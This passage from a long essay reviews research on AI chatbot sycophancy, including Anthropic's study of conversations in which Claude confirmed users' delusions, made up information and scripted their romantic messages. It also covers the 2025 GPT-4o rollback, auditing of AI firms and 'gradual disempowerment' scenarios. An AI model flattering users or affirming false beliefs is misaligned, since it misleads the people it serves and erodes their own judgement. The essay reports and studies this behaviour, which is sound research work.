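Cheng and colleagues calculated these rates only from answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For general advice, a typical model gave only 885 such answers to 3,027 questions, so a model that usually stays neutral could get a high rate from a small share of its answers. In the forum test, the forum had judged every writer to be at fault, so any mistake a model made counted as sycophancy, even if it had nothing to do with pleasing anyone. But the results on all three sets point the same way, and careless errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap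 with human advisers on the general questions.

In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was older than the April update that OpenAI withdrew. The April version was more sycophantic, but returning to an earlier one did not get rid of sycophancy.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the writer of a forum post and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

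| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, varying who supposedly wrote the reply | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants in the imagined quarrels to write to the other person. Half of those who had received approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproving ones. One reason may be that the approving replies mentioned the other person less often.

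In the third experiment, people whose chatbot approved of them rated its answers as 9% better, were 13% more likely to say they would use it again, and trusted it more. Many described it as objective or fair, but so did many people whose chatbot disapproved of them. Telling readers that an AI system had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence, so a warning label would probably not help much.

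The main weakness is the comparison between the two chatbots. In the live chat, the researchers used GPT-4o in both groups and told it to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who preferred the first chatbot may have liked flattery, or they may only have disliked being criticised. Nobody knew who had been right in the real quarrels, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. All three experiments recorded what people intended after one session, and none checked whether they later apologised.

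*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026, in Korean) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart that helps with the first problem because it included an ordinary chatbot. The 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages. The ordinary model had nearly the same effects as the validating one, so people who ask a chatbot for advice may get something close to the flattering version without requesting it.

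### Users who give up their own judgement

In laboratory studies, chats last a few minutes and the researchers choose the subject. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use instead. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. AI models read and rated the conversations, so no employee had to see them.

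They were looking for conversations that could disempower the user by leading them to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that went against their values. They called this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person did afterwards. The models rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human ratings, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

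Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for about 40% of use.

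In the summaries of severe cases, some users believed that their relatives or the secret services were watching them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Users usually brought the suspicion themselves, and after Claude agreed, they came back with a larger one. Others asked Claude to write all their messages to a romantic partner, and it told them which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Some later regretted sending the messages and wrote things like "it wasn't me". A few users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

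Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than average in every subject area. Ratings were well below average when users showed that they had acted against their own values, since people often regretted it, but above average when users had come to believe something false. The ratings were therefore useful for detecting harm when users knew that something had gone wrong, but misleading when users had been fooled.

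This is the most direct evidence that approval can hide the harm, although it has gaps. Few people press the rating buttons, and those who do may be unusual. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more candid one. Over the year the share of worrying conversations in this sample rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. New Claude models came out around then, but people may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The sample may also have included fewer complaints about ordinary tasks as models got better at them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of it.

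Sharma and colleagues then tested whether Anthropic's training would reward such answers. Companies usually train on a reward model, also called a preference model, rather than directly on thumbs ratings, and Anthropic's is meant to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 made-up prompts that invited it to take over the user's judgement, then had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger groups of answers. If the preference model had favoured harmful answers as users did, they should have become more common as the groups grew, but their frequency did not change much.

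A carefully built signal seems better than raw approval, which fits OpenAI's explanation that its main signal had kept sycophancy down until thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings diluted it. But Anthropic's preference model did not discourage these answers either. If something else, such as a change in the training data, had made them more common, the preference model would not have corrected it.

### Newer models

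Evidence that models have become less sycophantic is mixed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scores three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more sycophantic. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Google evidently reversed the increase, but the small difference between Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 could be due to chance. The rise was modest on average and came mostly from certain kinds of question and versions of the model. Google has since released Gemini 4, which the comparison does not include.

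Developers can make chatbots less flattering with little effort. Lee describes a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies affirming a delusion by 73.8%. Lee questions whether people want a chatbot with such an instruction, and Hall and Hart's experiment with 438 participants suggests that many don't.

### Repaired, or only less obvious?

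The events of April 2025 are some evidence that people will keep repairing their proxies. OpenAI released a bad model, noticed the problem within three days and had largely restored the old model by the fifth, without a new law or a whistleblower. In doing so, it gave up a version that its own test had suggested users liked. It corrected its mistake much faster than New York's police or Facebook did, and it published an unusually frank explanation.

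OpenAI could reverse the update quickly in April 2025 because it still had the earlier version of GPT-4o and the model had no means of keeping itself in service. Those conditions may not last. In the AXRP (2021) interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said, much as Clarke had, that people might become unable to undo such a change once they depended on AI systems that could stop them. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the last stage of the 2019 scenario and better evidence about the stage before, when people can still make repairs if they notice that they need to.

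OpenAI says that user feedback was among the signals that alerted it. This is compatible with the favourable A/B test, because a person may enjoy each compliment and still notice, after a weekend, that the chatbot calls everything she writes brilliant. The April version was so effusive that people noticed the pattern and complained in public. If the extra flattery had been a third as strong, users might have rated it just as favourably and not complained. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI will remove flattery that embarrasses it. The older GPT-4o had sided with some forum writers whom other people judged to be at fault, but this was not embarrassing enough for OpenAI to withdraw it that weekend.

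Measurements over several generations of models could help decide between the two views, provided that outsiders make them and developers can't train on the questions. If repair works, sycophancy should fall below its old level, including the mild kind that few people notice. If the signal for repair is corrupted, developers will remove the occasional spike and leave the rest. Gemini's return to where it started looks more like the second outcome, but the evidence is only two changes at one company.

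A longer experiment would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign people an agreeable or a candid assistant for six months, and ask them to rate its advice both on the day and once they knew how things had turned out. If people come to prefer the candid assistant, OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction is sound, and the company only has to wait longer for the ratings. If they are still happy with the agreeable one even though their quarrels last longer and their beliefs are less accurate, waiting won't help. This possibility is worth taking seriously because some users in Anthropic's data accepted something false and gave a thumbs-up. Developers would then need a check that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the facts he learned were true or whether he is speaking to his brother again.

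It would also help to know what companies do when candour drives customers away. OpenAI has promised to block a model that its users like if its testers object, and it could publish the cases in which it has done so. Cheng and colleagues doubt that a market will solve the problem, because harmful flattery also brings people back. They suggest that regulators require developers to test for sycophancy before each release.

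## The Office of Technology Assessment: what Winner thought institutions could do

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to warn it about the effects of new technologies. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform decisions before those effects arrive. The OTA did this work until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Cheng and colleagues' idea that developers should test chatbots for sycophancy before each release belongs to the same tradition. Winner published *Autonomous Technology* when the office was a few years old, and he expected little from the thinking behind it.

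### More studies and more lobbies

Winner summed up the standard remedy of his day as "empiricism plus renewed diligence". Researchers would forecast the effects of new technologies, and the government would tell people what they stood to lose, so that they could organise in time. He quotes a report, to which the economist Herbert Simon contributed, arguing that people presume a technical trend harmless because no group has the job of making the strongest possible case against it.

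Winner objected that help of this kind tends to come late, for the reasons the Skolts' story illustrates, and that it limits what people argue about. Someone who thinks in terms of costs and risks will ask how much the public would pay for clean rivers, or whether the noise of a city airport outweighs its convenience. Winner says people answer such questions "at the cash register". They argue about the airport's drawbacks but assume that there will be an airport.

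Winner's most serious objection was about the regulators. An agency that supervises power companies also has to keep the electricity running, so it works under the same pressures as the companies. He thought that whether people use a technology usually matters far more than how they use it. He suspected that new rules would only put "a more elegant administrative facade" on old ones that already served the machinery, which is another case of reverse adaptation. His example was a 1970 law that made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects and consider alternatives. The law had created a small industry of writing these studies, and he thought much of that work was public relations.

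That is too harsh on the law, which opponents of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline used to hold up construction for more than three years. But in 1973 Congress passed an act to end the lawsuits, and the oil companies built the pipeline, roughly as Winner would have predicted.

### Technology as legislation

Winner's alternative begins with the claim that technology is a form of legislation. If a town's roads are built so that its shops can be reached only by car, people who can't drive must depend on people who can, as surely as if a statute required it. Yet no one debates such arrangements as they would a bill. Winner compares the public's silence to the American founders sleeping through the Philadelphia convention of 1787.

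Winner then sets out what he might recommend, though his tone suggests he doesn't quite trust recommendations. The people who will live with a technology should help to plan and build it, and nonexperts should be able to understand it. Engineers should make it easy to change and avoid anything that permanently fixes how people live. Technologies that create less dependence are better, because people who rely for their existence on a system they can't control are not free to alter it. Finally, people should recover the ability to refuse a useful device.

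These rules have a large advantage over forecasting because they can be applied to what is already known about a technology. Nobody in 1962 could have predicted how the snowmobile would affect the reindeer, but the snowmobile's need for petrol was obvious, and the rule about dependence would have given the Skolts reason to be careful.

The rules also conflict with each other and with things people reasonably want. A diabetic who needs insulin depends completely on factories that make it by methods few patients could explain, and would be foolish to give it up. Winner acknowledges the benefits of technology ("I live here too") but does not say how to weigh them against dependence.

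Winner wrote that his own proposals had utopian overtones, and that perhaps his only innovation was to use his hat as a megaphone. New kinds of technology would have to compete with those already in place, and no one knew how to design them. He took the failure of the 1960s counterculture as a warning. Its members changed their music, drugs and clothes, and managers soon wore bell-bottoms too, but the counterculture left the technical structure of society alone.

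### Switching things off to learn

Winner's one practical method is epistemological Luddism, named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He proposed that people temporarily disconnect a technical system to learn what it does to them. He ruled out smashing machines and anything that would put lives at risk. A group would agree in advance to do without cars, television or the telephone for a time, and would record its discomforts as data. It could then decide whether to take the device back, and on what terms. A factory or school could do the same with part of its own system. The easiest version is to leave something unrepaired when it breaks down and see what happens.

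Winner thought that nobody had tried this, with the possible exception of the writer Paul Goodman. The Old Order Amish of Pennsylvania had come close. Some families installed telephones at home in the early 1900s. The church saw how the telephones affected the community and banned them from the house around 1910, though it later tolerated shared telephones in outbuildings. The Amish could do this because they already had a way of making decisions together, which the Skolts lacked, according to Pelto.

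Economists have since run something like Winner's experiment. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. They spent more time offline with friends and family, knew less about the news, held less polarised views on policy and reported being slightly happier. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. So people did learn something by disconnecting, as Winner had supposed they would. But each of them left a network that everybody else was still using, whereas Winner wanted whole groups to withdraw together, which is much harder to arrange.

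### An office that could not say no

*New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces how plans for the OTA dropped the aim of restraining technology before Congress created it. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who promoted the idea, wanted to manage the side effects of technical progress, especially on the environment. Industry was alarmed, and critics talked of "technology arrestment". At one hearing the economist Larry Ruff testified that societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past technology. Winner made much the same point about complexity, but Ruff concluded that the government should simply charge polluters a fee.

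Daddario responded by stressing that the office would only provide information. This also appealed to members of Congress because they had to judge spending on weapons and space using testimony from the agencies that wanted the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican supporter of the bill, said they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". When another congressman objected to a report that called the office's board a "policymaking body", the bill's manager agreed that the words were badly chosen.

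The law still charged the office with providing "early indications" of good and bad effects. Its board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. The office set out options without recommending one. No one on its staff had the job of making the strongest case against a technology, a gap identified in the report Winner quoted.

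Within these limits, the Office of Technology Assessment published about 750 reports and papers, with a budget that peaked at $21.3 million and, for most of its later years, a legal limit of 143 employees. Its defenders made their case in its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired the board, listed major laws that its work had fed into, among them the Clean Air Act and the Superfund law on toxic waste. One study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. Both sides cited its reports in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, which is good evidence that people trusted them. Houghton's list shows that Congress used the reports, but not that it would have decided differently without them.

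Houghton also praised the office for usually erring on the side of optimism and for studying "how institutions need to change to accommodate new technology". This is a strong example of what worried Winner, because the office helped institutions adapt to new technology but was seldom in a position to ask whether the technology should be changed to suit them.

### Late, or early and ignored?

The most common complaint about the office was that it was slow. A study could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before it was finished. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said the office's reports too often came well after the decision.

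Its work on oil tankers suggests a different problem, that foresight helps only if somebody acts on it. In 1975, fourteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, the office published a report on tanker safety and the prevention of oil spills. It reissued the report in 1990, and Congress then passed a law requiring new tankers to have double hulls. Winner had used a tanker wreck to show how far decisions are from the people who suffer from them, and in Alaska those people included fishermen.

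Critics closer to Winner's view thought the office asked too narrow a set of questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, faulted the office for neglecting the social effects of seemingly unrelated technologies when they interact, and the way one technology can set off a cascade of others, both of which are part of drift. The report also found that the office had not learned to draw on the informed views of ordinary people. Former staff strongly disputed this, and Houghton pointed out that nearly 15,000 people had taken part in a study of offshore energy that began in 1975. Winner, however, wanted people to take part in design, which goes further than taking part in a study.

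Politics damaged the office more than its slowness did. In the 1980s the office questioned President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had praised the office's quality controls, but it accused some staff of trying to discredit the plan. Three outside analysts reviewed the disputed study and commended it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. When Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill that funded the office, admitted that it had "done a good job" but said that other agencies could do the same work. Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of the original law, wrote that the office's supporters had won on the merits but lost narrowly on the politics.

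Congress stopped funding the office but did not repeal the law that created it, so the office still legally exists. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later took on some of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

Some members of Congress want the office back, largely because of AI. In October 2026 five representatives, four Democrats and a Republican, introduced a bill to rebuild it as the Congressional Office of Technology. The lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said that Congress "cannot continue flying blind" (Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). According to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026), the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and the bill specifies no funding. Earlier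 bills to revive the office failed.

The two-week limit addresses the old complaint about slowness, but it would make the office less useful against drift. In two weeks, experts can tell a committee only what somebody already knows. New research can take much longer, and Pelto needed years of visits to see what had happened at Sevettijärvi. Members would also have to want the answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) treats this, rather than the supply of experts, as the main difficulty in rebuilding the office.

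In the meantime, companies are filling the gap by offering Congress draft bills through their lobbyists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). One bill backed by AI companies would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That threshold might cover a sudden catastrophe, but it probably would not have covered the news feed or the flattering chatbot, because it would be hard to show that either was about to cause harm on that scale.

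### Lay panels in Denmark

Several European countries copied the OTA, and Denmark adapted the model in a way that Winner would have liked. In 1987 the new Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. The method put about fifteen ordinary citizens in charge. They spent two weekends studying the subject and writing their own questions, then questioned experts in public for a few days and wrote a report that the experts could correct only on points of fact. The first panel opposed genetic engineering of animals, and the Danish parliament left that work out of its first biotechnology research programme.

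Winner recommended something similar when he testified in April 2003 before the House science committee, which was preparing a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of billionths of a metre. He was wary of paying for more academic ethics. He said bioethicists had many fascinating things to say but rarely said no. He asked Congress to set up small panels of disinterested citizens, chosen much like juries, to hear experts, advocates and critics and then give advice.

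The resulting law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, adopted part of this. It called for regular public discussions "through mechanisms such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate", so an agency could claim to have complied by holding an open day. The law authorised $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology itself, and it also funded the research on ethics that Winner had been lukewarm about. It required the programme to consider whether nanotechnology might help to create AI that exceeds human capacity. The most ambitious exercise that followed was a forum in 2008, run by academics with federal money, in which about 75 people at six sites discussed using technology to enhance human abilities. Officials did not have to reply to them.

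Even in Denmark, Parliament could ignore a panel, but it had at least asked to hear from one. The Danish board also lost its government funding, around 2011, but survived as a private foundation. A body that may tell politicians what they don't want to hear needs funding they can't easily withdraw, and neither the OTA nor the Danish board had it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Fifteen citizens can't foresee the future any better than experts can. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He cites a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred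 roads.

Sevettijärvi fits this closely, since the Skolts could easily have refused the snowmobile only before they had any reason to.

Collingridge still thought control was possible, but that people should put less effort into forecasting and more into being able to correct mistakes. In his view, they should prefer technologies whose errors show up quickly and are easy to fix, and should keep alternatives available even when one option looks best. This is close to Winner's rule about flexibility, though Collingridge's reasoning was different. OpenAI could undo its flattering update within days largely because it had kept the old model.

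The dilemma doesn't always hold. Drug regulators get around the first half by making companies test a drug on a few thousand people before millions can buy it. That works because a drug's main effects appear in individual patients. A trial of snowmobiles on three families would have shown that they were faster than sleds but missed the inequality, which appeared only when nearly everyone had one.

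### The ozone layer

The best evidence against pessimism is that governments acted on the slow, invisible harm caused by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and largely succeeded. CFCs came into use around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor toxic, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. They are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them up and their chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody chose this outcome or could have guessed it in 1930, so it is as pure an example of technological drift as the snowmobile.

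In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, before anyone had observed any damage. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, largely because of their theory. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station fell steeply each spring, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to halve the use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2022 a UN scientific panel expected the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

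Christiano's scenario suggests that a country that slows down will fall behind the others. The Montreal Protocol addressed this problem by making it more expensive to stay out than to join. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs, and some goods made with them, from countries outside the treaty. From 1990, a fund also covered poorer countries' costs of switching. Christiano's essay does not consider this answer to competition, though it would be difficult to copy for software because it depended on trade in a few chemicals that customs officers could identify.

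Christiano also expected repairs to work only for a while, and repairs to the ozone regime have needed further repairs. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce those too. Then in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. Governments' own reports were the proxy, and they were wrong. Scientists caught the error because they were also measuring the air, which factories could not make look cleaner than it was.

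Each repair has worked so far, and people have understood it well enough to make the next one. The harm was also easier to remove than the harms from a news feed, because no manufacturer earned more when a refrigerant destroyed ozone. Once companies had a good substitute, they could give up CFCs at modest cost. In this respect the harm was more like the snowmobile's noise than Facebook's angry posts. The ozone case is therefore strong evidence that drift can be corrected, but much weaker evidence against the 2019 scenario.

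### Auditors for AI companies

A current American accord on AI is a good test of Winner's rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Control standards and board reviews have dates in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and a company faces no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

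Winner's suspicion about facades applies most obviously to auditing. An auditor examines how a company makes and runs its models, not whether it should build them. The schedule is also odd, because companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards to check. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had followed its procedures would have found little wrong in April 2025, because those procedures did not include a test for flattery.

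The companies will also hire the people who judge them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on chimney particles, when about 59% actually did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

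This suggests that the government's AI task force could cheaply improve the accord by assigning the auditors and paying them from a pool funded by all six companies. Otherwise a company that dislikes one auditor's findings can hire another, which is what Christiano feared would happen to the city's yearly study of crime. Rechecking the audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where anybody with the right instrument could measure the smoke again. No instrument measures whether an AI system is safe, so two honest auditors may disagree.

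Audits don't usually meet Winner's other rules. People affected by the models, such as patients or office workers, could sit on the body that decides what auditors look for, just as Danish citizens wrote the questions for the experts. Auditors could publish a summary that a nonexpert can follow. To follow the rule about flexibility, they could check that a company can quickly restore an earlier model and that its customers could cope if it did.

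Epistemological Luddism is the rule that would add most. A bank that uses AI to handle loan applications could switch it off for a week each year, and an auditor could report how many applications the staff processed without it. This would measure the bank's dependence on AI directly, and customers could understand the result. The bank would be tempted to rehearse for the test, as schools did for theirs, but training staff to handle loans without the software would preserve the ability the test is meant to protect.

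## Gradual disempowerment: losing control because people are no longer needed

A bank whose staff can no longer handle loans without software depends on that software. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry more about the bank, and every other institution, no longer depending on people. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because these systems needed people's work and cooperation, and that AI could remove that need.

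Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions in line. One is deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is unintended and exists because institutions can't run without people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second influence matters more, but they admit that it is hard to appreciate because no society has ever been without it. The lack of such a society also makes the claim hard to test.

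"Gradual Disempowerment" applies the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to be limited by the harm it did, since it needed living people to believe and spread it, but that limit doesn't apply to an ideology that AI systems can spread.

### From wages to representation

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as an example. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it in return for pay, and the customer can afford it because somebody pays her for her own work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may eventually do nearly all tasks better than people can. Workers would then have no other tasks to move to and would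 no longer receive most of the money.

Automation would also change taxes, and the change might be pleasant at first. Suppose a state taxes all income at 30% and, after automation, pays its citizens as much as they once earned in wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on profits | 12 | 81 |
| Payments to citizens | 0 | 60 |
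| Citizens' income from wages and payments, after tax | 42 | 81 |
| Left for the state to spend | 30 | 30 |

Citizens have almost twice as much as before, and the state has lost nothing. But in the first column, a state that ruined its workers would lose the tax on their wages and most of the tax on profits, since companies couldn't operate without them. In the second column, it could stop the payments and triple the money it has left, risking at most the 9 it collects from wages.

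Redistribution makes up for lost wages, but people then rely on the state just as the state stops relying on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Their precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Its citizens take less part in politics, and its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people. Pensioners are a better counterexample, because most no longer work, yet politicians court them for their votes. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while the rest of the population is still working and expects to grow old.

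Finally, AI systems could do the work of the police officers, soldiers and officials who carry out a state's orders, and could help a government predict unrest and stop it early. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, with less crime and better public services, but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources.

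### If the software did what people wanted

Nobody in this account has to mean harm, and every AI system may do what its owner asks. In both respects it resembles Winner's drift. But the steps in drift may go in different directions, while here each step replaces a person, so the steps add up. Kulveit and colleagues share Christiano's view of competition. A company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries whose citizens have less.

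Christiano's example of a city that trained software to reduce complaints about crime shows how the two accounts differ. If engineers made the software prevent real crimes and never cheat, they would remove the danger Christiano described in the first half of his essay. Kulveit and colleagues would still be worried, because the city would no longer need police officers who could refuse an unjust order. If instead the software cheated on every measure and could do only half of the city's jobs, the city would have a serious problem with proxies, but its workers could still go on strike.

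The accounts overlap, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to pursue harmful goals more effectively wherever institutions already reward those goals. They add the prospect that people will no longer be needed. Winner had a small-scale example of this in the machines that let McCormick do without his skilled moulders. Those moulders could look for work in another factory, but in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, displaced people would have nowhere else to find work.

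### A link to Winner through Dafoe

Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper does not cite Winner, but it does cite *On Technological Determinism*, a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance. Dafoe quotes a sentence from the chapter of *Autonomous Technology* in which Winner describes drift.

There is little sign that Winner's idea of drift reached Kulveit and colleagues through Dafoe. They cite Dafoe for the argument that economic and military competition limits what societies can do in the long run, even if people can ignore it for a while. They also cite a 2024 article that Dafoe co-wrote, which argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Winner's drift doesn't require competition, and he doubted that determinism was the right name for it. Kulveit and colleagues do write of institutions that "drift", but the word is too common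 to be evidence of Winner's influence.

"Gradual Disempowerment" cites Christiano's 2019 essay twice. It summarises Christiano as arguing that a sudden loss of control is unlikely, although the passage it quotes ends with "sudden breakdowns".

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts like this leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he accepts that gradual scenarios improve on older ones by including the economy, culture and the state, but argues that the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes matters worse. Real societies also contain people who notice what is happening, disagree about what it means, organise and fight. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI.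 He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

He also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States leaves more to companies. Political decisions can then fix a technology's path for a long time, as when a British law of 1846 set the country's railway gauge.

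Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, making governments and public opinion less able to restrain them. They say much less about open revolt, suggesting only that AI would help a state prevent it.

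Jedlička's example of the screenwriters partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, because the strike had force only while studios needed writers. A strike by people whom nobody needs costs their employer nothing. The example also supports Jedlička, because the writers acted while they were still needed. It is unclear whether enough people will do the same in time. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by economists, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, workers will have the most power to resist while their wages are rising, when they have the least reason to.

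*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives another reason people might not resist. People can recognise that they have lost a job or a vote, but if AI gradually changes their culture, it also changes what they want and the standards by which they would judge the loss. This could happen, but it is a dangerous argument to rely on, because anyone who treats contentment as a symptom of capture can no longer count contented people as evidence against the theory.

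Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that nothing guarantees societies will correct themselves when they face machines smarter than they are, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden uprising. His criticism therefore makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win.

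His most original idea is the "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. This is close to Merton's point that a public forecast can prevent what it predicts, but a forecast can also help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who believe transformative AI is coming feel pressure to build it first, which makes it come sooner. It also shows that such forecasts rest on theories of history as well as on technical knowledge. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal production and predicted that technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

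### Who would have the power instead?

Other critics accept that workers could lose their influence but ask who would gain it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has also studied AI-enabled coups, praises the point about culture but thinks the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on AI systems that don't do what their owners want or on a few people gaining control of everyone else. If AI does as it is told, its owners should still receive the profits, just as shareholders do today without understanding much about the companies they own.

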